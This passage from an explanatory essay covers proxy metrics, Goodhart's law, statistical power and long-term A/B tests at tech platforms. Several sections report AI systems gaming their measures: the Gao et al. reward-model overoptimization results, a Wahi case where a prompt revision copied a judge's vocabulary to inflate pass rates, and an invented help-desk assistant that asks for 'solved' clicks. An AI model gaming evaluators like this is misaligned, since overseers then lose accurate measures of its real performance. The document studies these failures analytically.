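Clicks would be a poor proxy even if we knew which cases were hard. Clicks on hard cases rose by 10 percentage points. If hard cases with a click had the same 30-day rate under both versions, and so did hard cases without one, that rise could have changed the overall rate for hard cases by at most 10 points. The rate fell by 15 points, so the surrogacy condition is false here.

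A forecast from old records would have wrongly predicted an improvement. Suppose that under the old version, 80% of hard-case customers who clicked still had a working connection after 30 days, compared with 10% of those who didn't click. For easy cases, suppose the figures were 95% and 25%. These rates reproduce the old total of 79.4%. Applying them to the new version's clicks gives a forecast of 83.6%, a gain of 4.2 points, but the total actually falls by 3 points.

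Looking at the clicks on easy and hard cases separately would not help either, since they rose in both. Bibaut and colleagues describe a case in which separating the groups could help. A change to a streaming service greatly increases viewing among subscribers who were unlikely to leave anyway, and slightly reduces it among those who were close to leaving. Total viewing rises while retention falls. The company could predict this if it could tell the two groups apart in advance.

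### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate measure, improving that measure is good for the outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The standard example is a drug for irregular heartbeats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that regulators approved the drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, and patients who had them were more likely to die of heart disease. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths.

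Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce an invented calculation, modelled on such drugs, that shows how this is possible even when the drug acts on survival only through the heartbeat. There are two types of patient, and doctors can't tell them apart:

- For 30% of patients, a regular heartbeat is vital. They survive 98% of the time with one and never without. The drug lowers their chance of having one from 98% to 79%.
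- The other 70% survive about equally well either way (99% with a regular heartbeat, 98% without). The drug raises their chance of having one from 2% to 99%.

Overall, the drug increases the share of patients with a regular heartbeat by 62 points, but survival falls by 5 points, because the drug helps the hearts of people who didn't need it and harms those who did. Giving everybody a regular heartbeat would raise survival by 30 points, so multiplying the two effects gives a predicted survival gain of about 19 points. That prediction would be correct if there were no hidden difference between patients.

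Yin and colleagues also calculate how strongly the surrogate must affect the outcome for the data usually available to rule out the paradox. In this example the threshold is about 37 points, and the actual effect is 30. So knowing that a regular heartbeat is good for patients on average isn't enough to rule out the paradox.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. Could the treatment do harm by a route that avoids the surrogate? Could a hidden cause explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters? Answering these questions takes judgement, but not a long experiment. Somebody at the help desk who read twenty conversations would probably notice all the advice to restart the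 router, and worry that the answer to the first question is yes.

### Picking winners from noisy results

A proxy that satisfies the surrogacy condition can still mislead a company that launches the versions that score best, because some of them score well by luck. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse. Economists use the term for auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize.

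Suppose that the true effects of the versions a company tries are spread around zero with variance v, and that each test adds random error with variance s (unrelated to the proxy S). If both follow the normal bell curve, then:

expected true effect = measured effect × v / (v + s)

With v = 1 and s = 4, the true effects typically differ from zero by about 1 percentage point, and the measurements are typically off by about 2. Only a fifth of the variation among the company's test results comes from real differences between versions, so the company should expect the true gain to be a fifth of any measured gain. For a measured gain of 3 points, the expected true gain is 3 × 1/5, or 0.6 points, and there is about a 25% chance that the new version is worse than the old one. A test with four times as many customers would cut s to 1, and the expected true gain would then be 1.5 points for the same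 measured gain.

Mudd and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. Shrinking every result by the same formula brought the first estimates about 12% closer to the repeat results. A version that shrinks very large effects less brought them 21% closer. Large effects are rare, but they occur more often than a bell curve predicts, so the simple formula shrinks them too much.

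This kind of noise makes gains look bigger than they are, but it can't by itself explain why an outcome falls as the proxy rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes this point with the same formula, in which a higher measured score still implies a higher expected true score, but the true score is expected to rise by less. The 3-point loss at the help desk must therefore have another cause.

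Noise can also make a bad proxy look good. Suppose the help desk runs many experiments with new versions that make no difference. By chance, the new version's group will get more of the easy cases in some experiments and fewer in others, so clicks and lasting solutions will tend to look better or worse together. Someone who plotted all the experiments could then conclude that raising clicks raises lasting solutions. Sigerson and colleagues warn that companies get this false pattern when they compare short-run and long-run results across many past experiments with weak effects.

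### Goodhart's law

A proxy is most reliable when nobody is trying to raise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people use it to control something, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the reason with a model that can give three answers, one of them rare and bad but highly scored. The same thing could happen at the help desk. Suppose that for one kind of fault the assistant has three possible replies:

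- 49% of the time it diagnoses the fault. Customers click "solved" 80% of the time, and 75% of the problems stay solved.
- 49% of the time it gives general tips, with 50% clicks and 40% staying solved.
- 2% of the time it suggests a restart and cheerfully asks for a click, with 95% clicks and 20% staying solved.

Across these replies, click rate has a correlation of 0.84 with the rate of lasting solutions, so an analyst who only observes them would find clicks an excellent proxy. The company then has the assistant write several drafts for each customer and send the one with the highest expected click rate.

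| Drafts per customer | "Solved" clicks | Still solved after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 57% |
| 5 | 81% | 69% |
| 50 | 90% | 40% |
| 100 | 93% | 27% |

When the software chooses from five drafts, it mostly replaces general tips with diagnoses, which helps customers. When it chooses from 50, at least one draft is usually the bad reply, and the software picks it. The company's records from before the change contain few examples of that reply, so checking them is unlikely to reveal the problem.

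Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in experiments with GPT-3 models. They used a large reward model (a model that scores answers) in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models to imitate its scores. When they optimised a language model against one of the small reward models, the large one's score rose and then fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of many answers. For the second method, the curve closely followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The problem was less severe when the small reward models were trained on more data. Because the large reward model replaced human judges, the experiment can't show what people would have thought of the answers.

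Whether hard optimisation of a proxy backfires depends partly on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measured score as the true value plus an error. With bell-curve errors, choosing the highest scores does little damage. If huge errors are more common than hugely good answers, the top scores belong mostly to answers whose scores are far too high, and among these a higher score can even go with a lower true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the range between these cases, in which optimisation goes from useful to ineffective to harmful. A company can't easily tell which case it faces, because ordinary data contain few extreme errors.

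*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The "regressional" variant is selection on noise, and the "extremal" variant is pushing a system into conditions where the old correlation no longer holds. In the "causal" variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the outcome. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a product whose users tend to be active on day 60 if they are active on day 7. A team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7, but for a new reason that has little to do with activity on day 60.

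In the "adversarial" variant, someone or something exploits the measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case in which an automated process revised the instructions for a language model that looks for defects, while a second model judged the first model's explanations. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change. Nobody had retrained the model, so the same thing can happen to a company that only edits prompts.

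Wahi also argues against treating Goodhart's law as inevitable. If a judge gives every answer exactly ten points too many, its scores are wrong but it still ranks the answers perfectly, so no amount of selection by those scores does harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour particular answers that the system can produce.

### A different mix of users and tasks

A company can get the wrong answer even if it measures the real outcome perfectly, because the people and problems in the test can differ from those it serves later. Suppose another new version raises the share of lasting solutions by 2 percentage points on easy cases and lowers it by 10 on hard ones. If 10% of the cases in the test are hard, the overall share rises by 0.8 points. But if 20% of cases over the whole year are hard, the same version lowers the share by 0.4 points.

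Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it only gives both versions the same mix of customers. A two-week test in a calm summer will include few of the people whose lines a winter storm damages. Sigerson and colleagues note that short tests include too many heavy users, and that the user base also changes as new people join. If the company records which cases are hard, it can recalculate the average for the mix it expects, but it can't do this for customers who never appeared in the test.

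A benchmark has the same weakness, because its designers decide the mix when they choose the questions. They usually give every question equal weight, even though a bad answer does far more harm to a shop that can't take card payments than to someone whose film keeps pausing.

A change in the mix of cases can also make an unchanged system look worse. If hard cases grow from 20% to 30%, the old help-desk assistant's rate of lasting solutions drops from 79.4% to 75.1%, although it handles each type of case as well as before. An improvement elsewhere could cause this shift, such as a better help page that lets customers solve easy problems without opening the chat. OpenAI's Codex team had to consider a similar explanation when complaints grew while people were using the tool with more complicated setups.

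The link between proxy and outcome also varies with the kind of change being tested. The workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for changes to feed ranking. A help desk that learned how clicks relate to the outcome by testing layouts of its chat window would have little reason to trust that relationship when testing a new language model.

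### Why a biased proxy can still lead to the right decision

To decide whether to launch, a company only needs to know the direction of the effect, and perhaps whether it exceeds some minimum. If clicks always overstated the gain in lasting solutions threefold, the company would still pick the right versions. Two organisations at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop reported that surrogates built from ordinary user records, which probably contained bias, mostly led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome. The participants cautioned that companies have few long experiments to compare against, so these checks can easily miss a problem.

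A biased proxy can even be a better guide than the outcome itself, if the outcome is very noisy. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, measure a proxy's quality by how closely its measured effect tracks the true effect on the outcome:

quality = alignment / √(1 + noise / variance of true effects)

Alignment is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The outcome's alignment with itself is 1, but with the noise from the earlier example (s = 4, v = 1), its quality is only 1/√5, or 0.45. A proxy with an alignment of 0.6 and a noise ratio of 0.5 has a slightly higher quality, 0.49. With ten times as many users, the outcome's quality rises to 0.85 and the proxy's only to 0.59, so the best metric depends on the size of the test. Tripuraneni and colleagues used this idea to build proxies from 307 real A/B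 tests of a recommendation system.

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, found a similar pattern in 15 A/B tests at Netflix. The team wanted to increase plays, but clicks were about six times as sensitive to changes. Chou estimated that choosing changes by clicks alone would have increased plays more than choosing them by plays alone, even in tests with 25 million users per group. A weighted mix of the two did best. Plays are also a fairly quick measure, though, so these results don't show whether subscribers are happier a year later.

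Chou's simulations also show that a company relying on the proxy alone launches versions with no effect on the outcome more often as its tests get larger, because a large test can detect even a tiny effect on the proxy. The problem would be worse for the help-desk version that tells everyone to restart the router. That version really does increase clicks, so testing it on more customers would only make the company more certain that it should launch.

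## What delay, missing ratings and noise hide

A company can miss a real decline even if it measures the outcome itself rather than a proxy. It may have checked too few conversations, heard from an unrepresentative group of users, or counted the results too early.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

As an invented illustration, suppose that the help-desk assistant gives wrong answers in 2.0% of conversations, and that a new version raises this to 2.2%. At a million conversations a month, that is 2,000 more wrong answers. The number of conversations an A/B test needs to detect such a change is roughly:

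number in each group ≈ 16 × variance / difference²

*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule for the industry's usual settings, which are a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size, known as 80% power. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) explains how the 16 follows from those settings. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero (the standard error is the typical size of the random error). For 80% of tests to reach that threshold, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 from zero. The square of 2.8 is 7.84, and doubling it, because both groups are noisy, gives nearly 16.

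For a yes-or-no result, the variance is the rate times one minus the rate, here 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The company needs 16 × 0.0196 / 0.002², or about 78,000 conversations in each group, and somebody has to judge whether each answer was right. If it can judge only 1% of conversations, it needs about 7.8 million in each group. Detecting a rise half as large would take four times as many.

With 10,000 judged conversations per group, the test would detect the rise only about 17% of the time. In about one test in six, the worse version would score better. If the company tried twelve such changes in a year, it would block about two and release the other ten, and the rate of wrong answers would double to 4%. The company could truthfully report "no significant difference" for each of those ten, and a busy manager may read that as "no difference".

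The company needs more judged conversations if the judgements are unreliable. Suppose the grader misses a fifth of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 3% of the right ones. Most of the answers it flags are then right, and the company needs about 290,000 judged conversations per group instead of 78,000. It also needs more if the same people appear repeatedly, because ten conversations with one customer contain less information than one conversation with each of ten customers. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) notes that companies often correct for this when they analyse an experiment but forget to when they plan one, so their experiments are too small.

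Kohavi and colleagues have worked on tens of thousands of A/B tests, and report that changes to websites typically improve a metric by less than 1% of its previous value. They were sceptical of a published claim that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%, which came from a test with 919 visits, so they repeated the test on three websites with a total of 7.1 million users. The combined estimate was a rise of 0.21%. Even with that many users, they could not distinguish this from zero, but they could rule out anything close to 55%. A large test can't prove that a change is harmless, but it can put a limit on how much harm is plausible. A new language model changes every answer, so its effects may well be larger than those of a rounded button, and easier to detect.

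### Twenty-five advertising experiments

Some outcomes vary so much between people that even a million users are too few to measure an effect precisely. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 experiments by large American retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on the advertisements. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers. The companies had assigned the advertisements at random and could link them to individual customers' purchases or new accounts, so they were measuring something very close to profit. Even so, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an advertiser might learn only that its return was somewhere between a 40% loss and a 60% profit.

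The working version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains this with a typical retailer. Customers spend an average of $7 each during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The campaign costs 14 cents per person. With a profit margin of 50%, it earns a 25% return if it raises sales by 35 cents per person. An experiment with 200,000 people would fail to detect this increase 74% of the time, while one with two million would nearly always detect it. Determining whether a campaign was worth the money is even harder. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

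Giving up random assignment would make matters worse. Lewis and Rao give an example in which an advertisement pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who saw it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't, that difference is 600 times the effect the advertiser is trying to measure. An AI company that compares customers who chose a new version with those who kept the old one has the same problem.

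An AI company that judged its updates by revenue per customer might need samples as large as these, but many other outcomes are much less noisy. In the retailer's case, the standard deviation was about ten times the average. For "still solved after 30 days" at the help desk, it is about half the average, so the company would need to follow only about 2,900 customers in each group to detect the invented fall from 79.4% to 76.4%. It could recruit them in a few days but would then have to wait a month for the results.

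### Benchmarks with a few hundred tasks

A benchmark score is also an estimate, although companies often publish it without a margin of error. Suppose a model solves 80% of a benchmark's 500 tasks. If the company compares two such scores as independent results, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A real decline of 2 points would be statistically significant only about one time in eight. By the rule above, the company would need about 6,400 tasks to detect it reliably.

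Comparing the versions task by task gives a much more precise result, because they usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. If they get different results on only 50 of the 500, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise from a model's answers changing between attempts. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, much of the noise came from the answers. A company can reduce that part without writing new questions by having the model answer each one several times.

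Published margins of error are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a company needs four times as many tasks as it thinks. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. A small benchmark therefore gives a company only weak evidence about whether a model got worse, whether the score holds steady or drops by a point or two.

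### Faults that affect few requests

An average can hide a severe fault if the fault affects few people. Anthropic's wrong-server bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic didn't publish how much more often those requests failed. If their failure rate rose from 2% to 22%, the people affected would see eleven times as many failures, but the overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.16%. Detecting that rise would take about 120,000 judged requests in each group.

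If the engineers knew which requests had gone to the wrong servers, about 40 of them and 40 ordinary ones would be enough to detect the problem. It therefore helps to record each request's server, software version and language, and to compare failure rates across each. But a company that makes 100 such comparisons should expect about five false alarms at the usual 5% significance threshold, even if nothing is wrong.

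The calculation also accounts only for random variation between requests. During monitoring, the company usually compares this week with last week, and people's questions change from week to week. If the failure rate normally moves between 1.8% and 2.3% because weekend users ask different things, an extra 0.16 percentage points will not stand out. Judging more requests would not help, because the company would only measure the weekly swings more precisely.

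### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a company checks 100,000 randomly chosen conversations for some dangerous behaviour and finds none. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000. So the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.003%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because when a check finds none, the limit is about three divided by the number of cases checked.

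A rate of 0.003% can mean many cases at a large service. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At 0.003% of messages, the behaviour would occur 78,000 times a day. If the grader recognises only half of the dangerous cases, the true rate could be twice the 0.003% limit.

It takes even more data to show that a rare failure has become more common. To detect a doubling from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, the company needs about 2.4 million judged conversations in each group. At either rate, a test set of a few thousand ordinary conversations will probably contain no such failures.

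### Who leaves a rating

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free to collect, but few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and 2% of conversations had at least one rated turn.

A low response rate is a problem mainly when the people who respond are not typical. Suppose that 90% of users are satisfied, and that 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Of every 10,000 users, 90 would leave a positive rating and 40 a negative one, so only 69% of the ratings would be positive. With ten million users, the margin of error would be smaller, but the result would still be 69% instead of 90%.

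The biased figure could still show which of two versions is better, as long as the version does not affect who leaves a rating. But a new version might affect this. Suppose it lowers satisfaction from 90% to 85% but ends each reply with a friendly request for feedback, which doubles the share of satisfied users who leave a rating. The share of positive ratings would rise from 69% to 74%.

Some evidence suggests that unhappy users are more likely to speak up. Nam and colleagues had a language model look for praise or annoyance in the developers' next messages. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) found a similar but smaller imbalance in 148,715 longer ChatGPT conversations, with users expressing dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447. A user who wants a better answer has to write back, whereas a satisfied one can leave, but neither study measured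 how the silent users felt.

Ratings can also be too positive. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the scores that people gave with what they said when an AI system interviewed them about the same experience. People were much more lenient in their scores than in the interviews, and the two agreed only weakly. A company therefore has to find out how the people who didn't rate felt, rather than assume that its ratings are too negative and adjust them upwards.

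### Errors that users do not notice

Users can't report an error they haven't recognised, such as a missed drug interaction. An update can therefore reduce complaints while increasing errors. Suppose the old version of a help-desk assistant makes 30 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones in every 1,000 conversations, and the new version makes 10 obvious and 40 subtle ones. If half of the obvious errors lead to a complaint and none of the subtle ones do, complaints fall from 15 to 5 while errors rise from 40 to 50.

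Potts and Sudhof tried to measure how often this happens by having Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. In some of the failures with no overt sign, ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the user meant to ask, and in others the user accepted a confident wrong answer. Visible failures were especially associated with software development, where people can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

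The 79% probably overstates how often users were fooled. Nearly two thirds of the conversations had only one message and one reply, so users may have noticed errors and left without saying so. In longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem in 50% of failures. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The failure rate dropped from about 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so none could object. The study gives good reason to think that complaints miss at least half of failures, but it can't show whether users of current models notice more or fewer of them.

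### Outcomes that have not happened yet

If an outcome takes a month to measure, a company that wants a figure sooner has to decide how to count unfinished cases. Suppose a help desk counts a problem as solved unless the customer comes back within 30 days. With the old version, 20% of customers come back, and with the new version 25% will, spread evenly over the month in both cases. Ten days after the launch, the new version's cases are only five days old on average, so about 4% of its customers have come back. A dashboard that counts unfinished cases as solved would show 96% solved for the new version and 80% for the old one.

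Counting unfinished cases as failures causes the opposite error. Advertisers have studied this for years because they pay for conversions, which are purchases or other actions that may follow long after someone clicks on an advertisement. In the data for the classic paper, Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), conversions could arrive up to a month after the click. A missing conversion could therefore mean that the person wasn't going to convert or that it was too early to tell. Chapelle added a second model that predicts the delay, which is one of several ways to correct for unfinished cases.

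Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, show how long the delays are in data from the advertising company Criteo. About 30% of conversions came within an hour of the click, but half came after more than a day and 13% after more than two weeks. If the company counts every missing conversion as a failure, then:

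observed rate = true rate × share of conversions that have already arrived

If 4% of the people who click on an advertisement eventually buy, but only half of those buyers do so within a day, the measured purchase rate after one day will be 2%. A company that then compared the advertisement with last month's, which has had more time to produce purchases, would judge the new one half as good as it is.

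An A/B test avoids part of this problem because cases in both groups have had the same time to finish. The comparison can still be wrong if one version's results arrive more slowly. Suppose the new help-desk assistant finds more damaged cables, and a replacement takes four days to arrive. After two days, those customers still have a broken connection, while customers who only restarted their routers are briefly back online.

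The damage can be greater if the system keeps learning from its results. A help-desk assistant that updated itself every night would count the cable customers as failures and learn to recommend restarts instead. It would then suggest fewer replacements and so collect less evidence that could correct the mistake. Waiting for the final outcome also has a drawback. Yasui and colleagues calculate that an advertiser would have to wait at least two weeks to label about 90% of cases correctly, and by then its campaigns and products may have changed.

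Some systems therefore count every new case as a failure at first and add it to the training data again as a success if a purchase follows. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) notes that many such methods rely on a stable pattern of delays, but the pattern changes during a sales promotion. In an A/B test reported in *TWICE* (2026), a new way of handling late conversions increased revenue by about 1.9% over the existing system.

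## Platform experiments that ran for months or years

Some companies have kept an A/B test running for months after they could have made a decision, to see whether the early result lasts. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users each run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. But they could count only a few platforms (seven or more) that sometimes test a single feature for three months or longer. Nearly all the published results are measures of activity, such as hours watched or the number of days someone opened the app.

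### How often the early result points the wrong way

Most of the workshop's participants thought that effects rarely change direction. The participants also said that published research probably overstates how common reversals are, because they are more interesting than results that hold.

Microsoft's experience supports them. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, reported that they "could not find a single experiment" in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. This definition of a reversal is strict, because an early gain that turned into a clear loss would count only if the gain had also been significant. But it includes the case that a company would regret most, where it launches a change on apparently solid evidence and the change turns out to be harmful.

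### 200 tests at Netflix

The most systematic comparison, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), examines whether Netflix would have made the same decisions after only 14 days of testing. The tests covered the algorithms that personalise what Netflix shows its members. They compared 1,098 new versions with the existing one, and each test ran for at least 63 days.

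The outcome was a daily measure of each member's behaviour, which Netflix doesn't name, averaged over the 63 days. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts a member's 63-day average from the first 14 daily values, then compared the predictions for the new and old versions. So the proxy was the first 14 days of the same measure. The workshop's participants said a better proxy is often hard to find.

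Decisions based on the forecast matched decisions based on the full two months about 95% of the time. If Netflix launched every version with a statistically significant gain, 79% of the versions it launched on the forecast would also have qualified after two months. The forecast would have found 65% of all the versions that qualified. For every 1,000 versions, these percentages imply roughly the following:

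- 95 versions deserve a launch on the two-month results.
- The forecast picks 62 of them and misses 33.
- It also picks 17 versions that don't qualify after two months.

A team that rejected every version would therefore have agreed with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time, so the forecast's 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. A more reassuring result is that a team using the forecast would never have launched a version that showed a significant loss after two months. The main drawback is that it would have missed some improvements. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could accept this because it could run up to four times as many two-week tests, and 53% more would make up for the missed gains. Their argument assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the original ones and that gains from separate launches can be added together.

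The design also makes agreement more likely, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. Suppose a change raises the measure by 1 point for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2 points for the remaining seven weeks. The average over the whole period is still slightly positive, so the comparison would show no reversal, even though members are worse off by the end and may stay that way. Two months is also short for a subscription that people may keep for years. The study is good evidence that two-week results can replace two-month results when a company adjusts its recommendations, but it doesn't cover effects that take a year to appear.

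### Four reversals

The workshop's participants named three kinds of change where reversals are more likely: aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until the players leave; certain pricing tests, where the result depends on how far ahead customers book; and changes to the quality or relevance of what people see. The best-documented examples involve the third kind.

Four such experiments are standard examples. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes one at Facebook and one at YouTube. A 2023 *Analytics at Meta* blog entry quotes Meta's data scientists on a year-long test of Facebook notifications. Song, Shi and Fu deliberately made Microsoft's Bing search engine worse for some of its users in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (2013).

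| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only a few, relevant notifications | Usage falls | After a year, usage is higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook removes filters against clickbait and pages full of adverts | After one month, people see about 0.4% more posts | After two years, overall activity is lower |
| YouTube ranks tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | After three months, watch time has recovered and is higher than in the holdout |
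| Bing uses a worse ranking program | Visits per user rise for three days | Visits fall, significantly so after almost two weeks |

In all four experiments, users needed time to notice a difference in quality. A clickbait headline works because readers can't judge the article before they click. One disappointing article won't make someone give up Facebook, but after a few dozen they may open it less often. A short test mostly measures how people react to a headline or a notification, while a long one also measures what they have come to expect from the service. A two-week test would probably have misled the company in every case except Bing's.

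The Bing experiment shows in the most detail how this happens. It enrolled 2.2 million users for 47 days in early 2011, and about half of them got results from an older ranking program. Someone in that group who searched for "yahoo email" got Yahoo's home page, a how-to article and a Wikipedia page at the top. People had to rephrase their searches, so the number of different queries per session rose by more than 2% on the first day. A company that judged popularity by counting searches would have thought the worse program was more popular.

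Microsoft could have spotted the damage immediately with a better metric. Song and colleagues counted a search as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. This success rate dropped as soon as the ranking got worse, long before people began to visit less often. A company can therefore use a quick measure of whether people found what they wanted as an alternative to a longer test.

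Most searches still had the same top results, so users with the worse ranking were active on only 0.3% fewer days on average. But Song and colleagues also looked at about 5,000 people in each group who, after the third week, had made at least one of the roughly 450 worst-affected searches. Among those with the worse ranking, visits fell by about 5% within days and later by as much as 20%. The share of their Bing searches that just looked for a known website, such as Facebook, rose from about 40% to as much as 64%. Their click rate then recovered, though the ranking was as bad as before, because they were making fewer difficult searches.

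The evidence for the other three reversals is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and give no figure for the decline. Facebook may also have improved its filters during those two years, so the later result may reflect more than the original change. The YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. Meta's data scientists say that usage "started inching back up", but the quoted passage doesn't give the size of the fall or the rise. The results are plausible in direction and consistent with each other, but nobody outside the companies can check them.

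### How Google measured what users learn

Google found a way to measure changing expectations directly. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people who see poor adverts in search results learn to ignore them. A simple comparison can't answer this because a group that sees more adverts has more to click on, and this immediate effect is much larger than any gradual change in attitude.

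Google therefore ran each test for about three months and then showed both groups the same adverts. If one group still clicked less often, its earlier experience had to be the reason. To track the change during the test, Google also gave the new version to a different random set of users each day. These users had nearly always seen the old version before, so comparing them with the long-term group on the same day showed how much the long-term group had learned.

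Across ten changes to the advertising system, people's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off. The researchers' longer paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes this to the quality of the adverts people had previously seen or clicked, including the pages those adverts led to. Google later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. They conclude that "more ads equals more money" is misguided in the long run, although short tests might support it.

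The experiments followed browser cookies rather than people, so anyone who deleted their cookies dropped out. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that this flaw would be unlikely to produce effects that advert quality reliably predicts. Their argument is good, but it rests on a few three-month studies.

### Effects that grow or shrink

More often, an effect keeps its direction but changes in size. People may try a new feature because it is new and then lose interest, which researchers call a novelty effect. Pinterest's notification badges at first increased the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The workshop's participants agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often these effects would change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data.

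Other effects grow over time. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the increase grew over a test of more than four months. The music service Pandora gave listeners different amounts of audio advertising for 21 months. Those who heard more adverts listened less, and Sigerson and colleagues report that effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. In 2018 Facebook showed some users a feed ordered mostly by time. After ten days they spent 3% less time on it, and their time on it was still falling when the experiment ended.

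Participants estimated that when a social network changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along a smooth curve, it reaches about 28% of its final size by day 14 and averages about 15% over the first two weeks. A change that eventually reduces daily users by 1% would therefore look like a loss of about 0.15% in a two-week test, which random variation could easily hide. The company would see no significant difference, rather than a reversal, and would launch the change and lose the users later.

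A low rate of reversals is therefore only partly reassuring. For example, a badge that interrupts people might be worth adding if it increases daily users by 7%, but not if it increases them by 2.5%.

### Which experiments companies continue

Companies don't choose at random which tests to continue. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually stop ordinary tests that show very large effects, and reserve long holdouts for the most important changes. They are especially quick to stop a test that looks bad. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's cut in notifications both looked bad at first, and the companies discovered the eventual benefits only because they kept the experiments running. We don't know how many similar ideas other teams have dropped after two weeks.

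The published evidence also comes from a small group of people. Four people who helped write the 2026 workshop report had also helped write the earlier workshop report that supplied the Facebook and YouTube examples, and two of their other 2026 co-authors had worked on the Netflix study. The experts' opinions and the studies they cite therefore don't independently confirm each other, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

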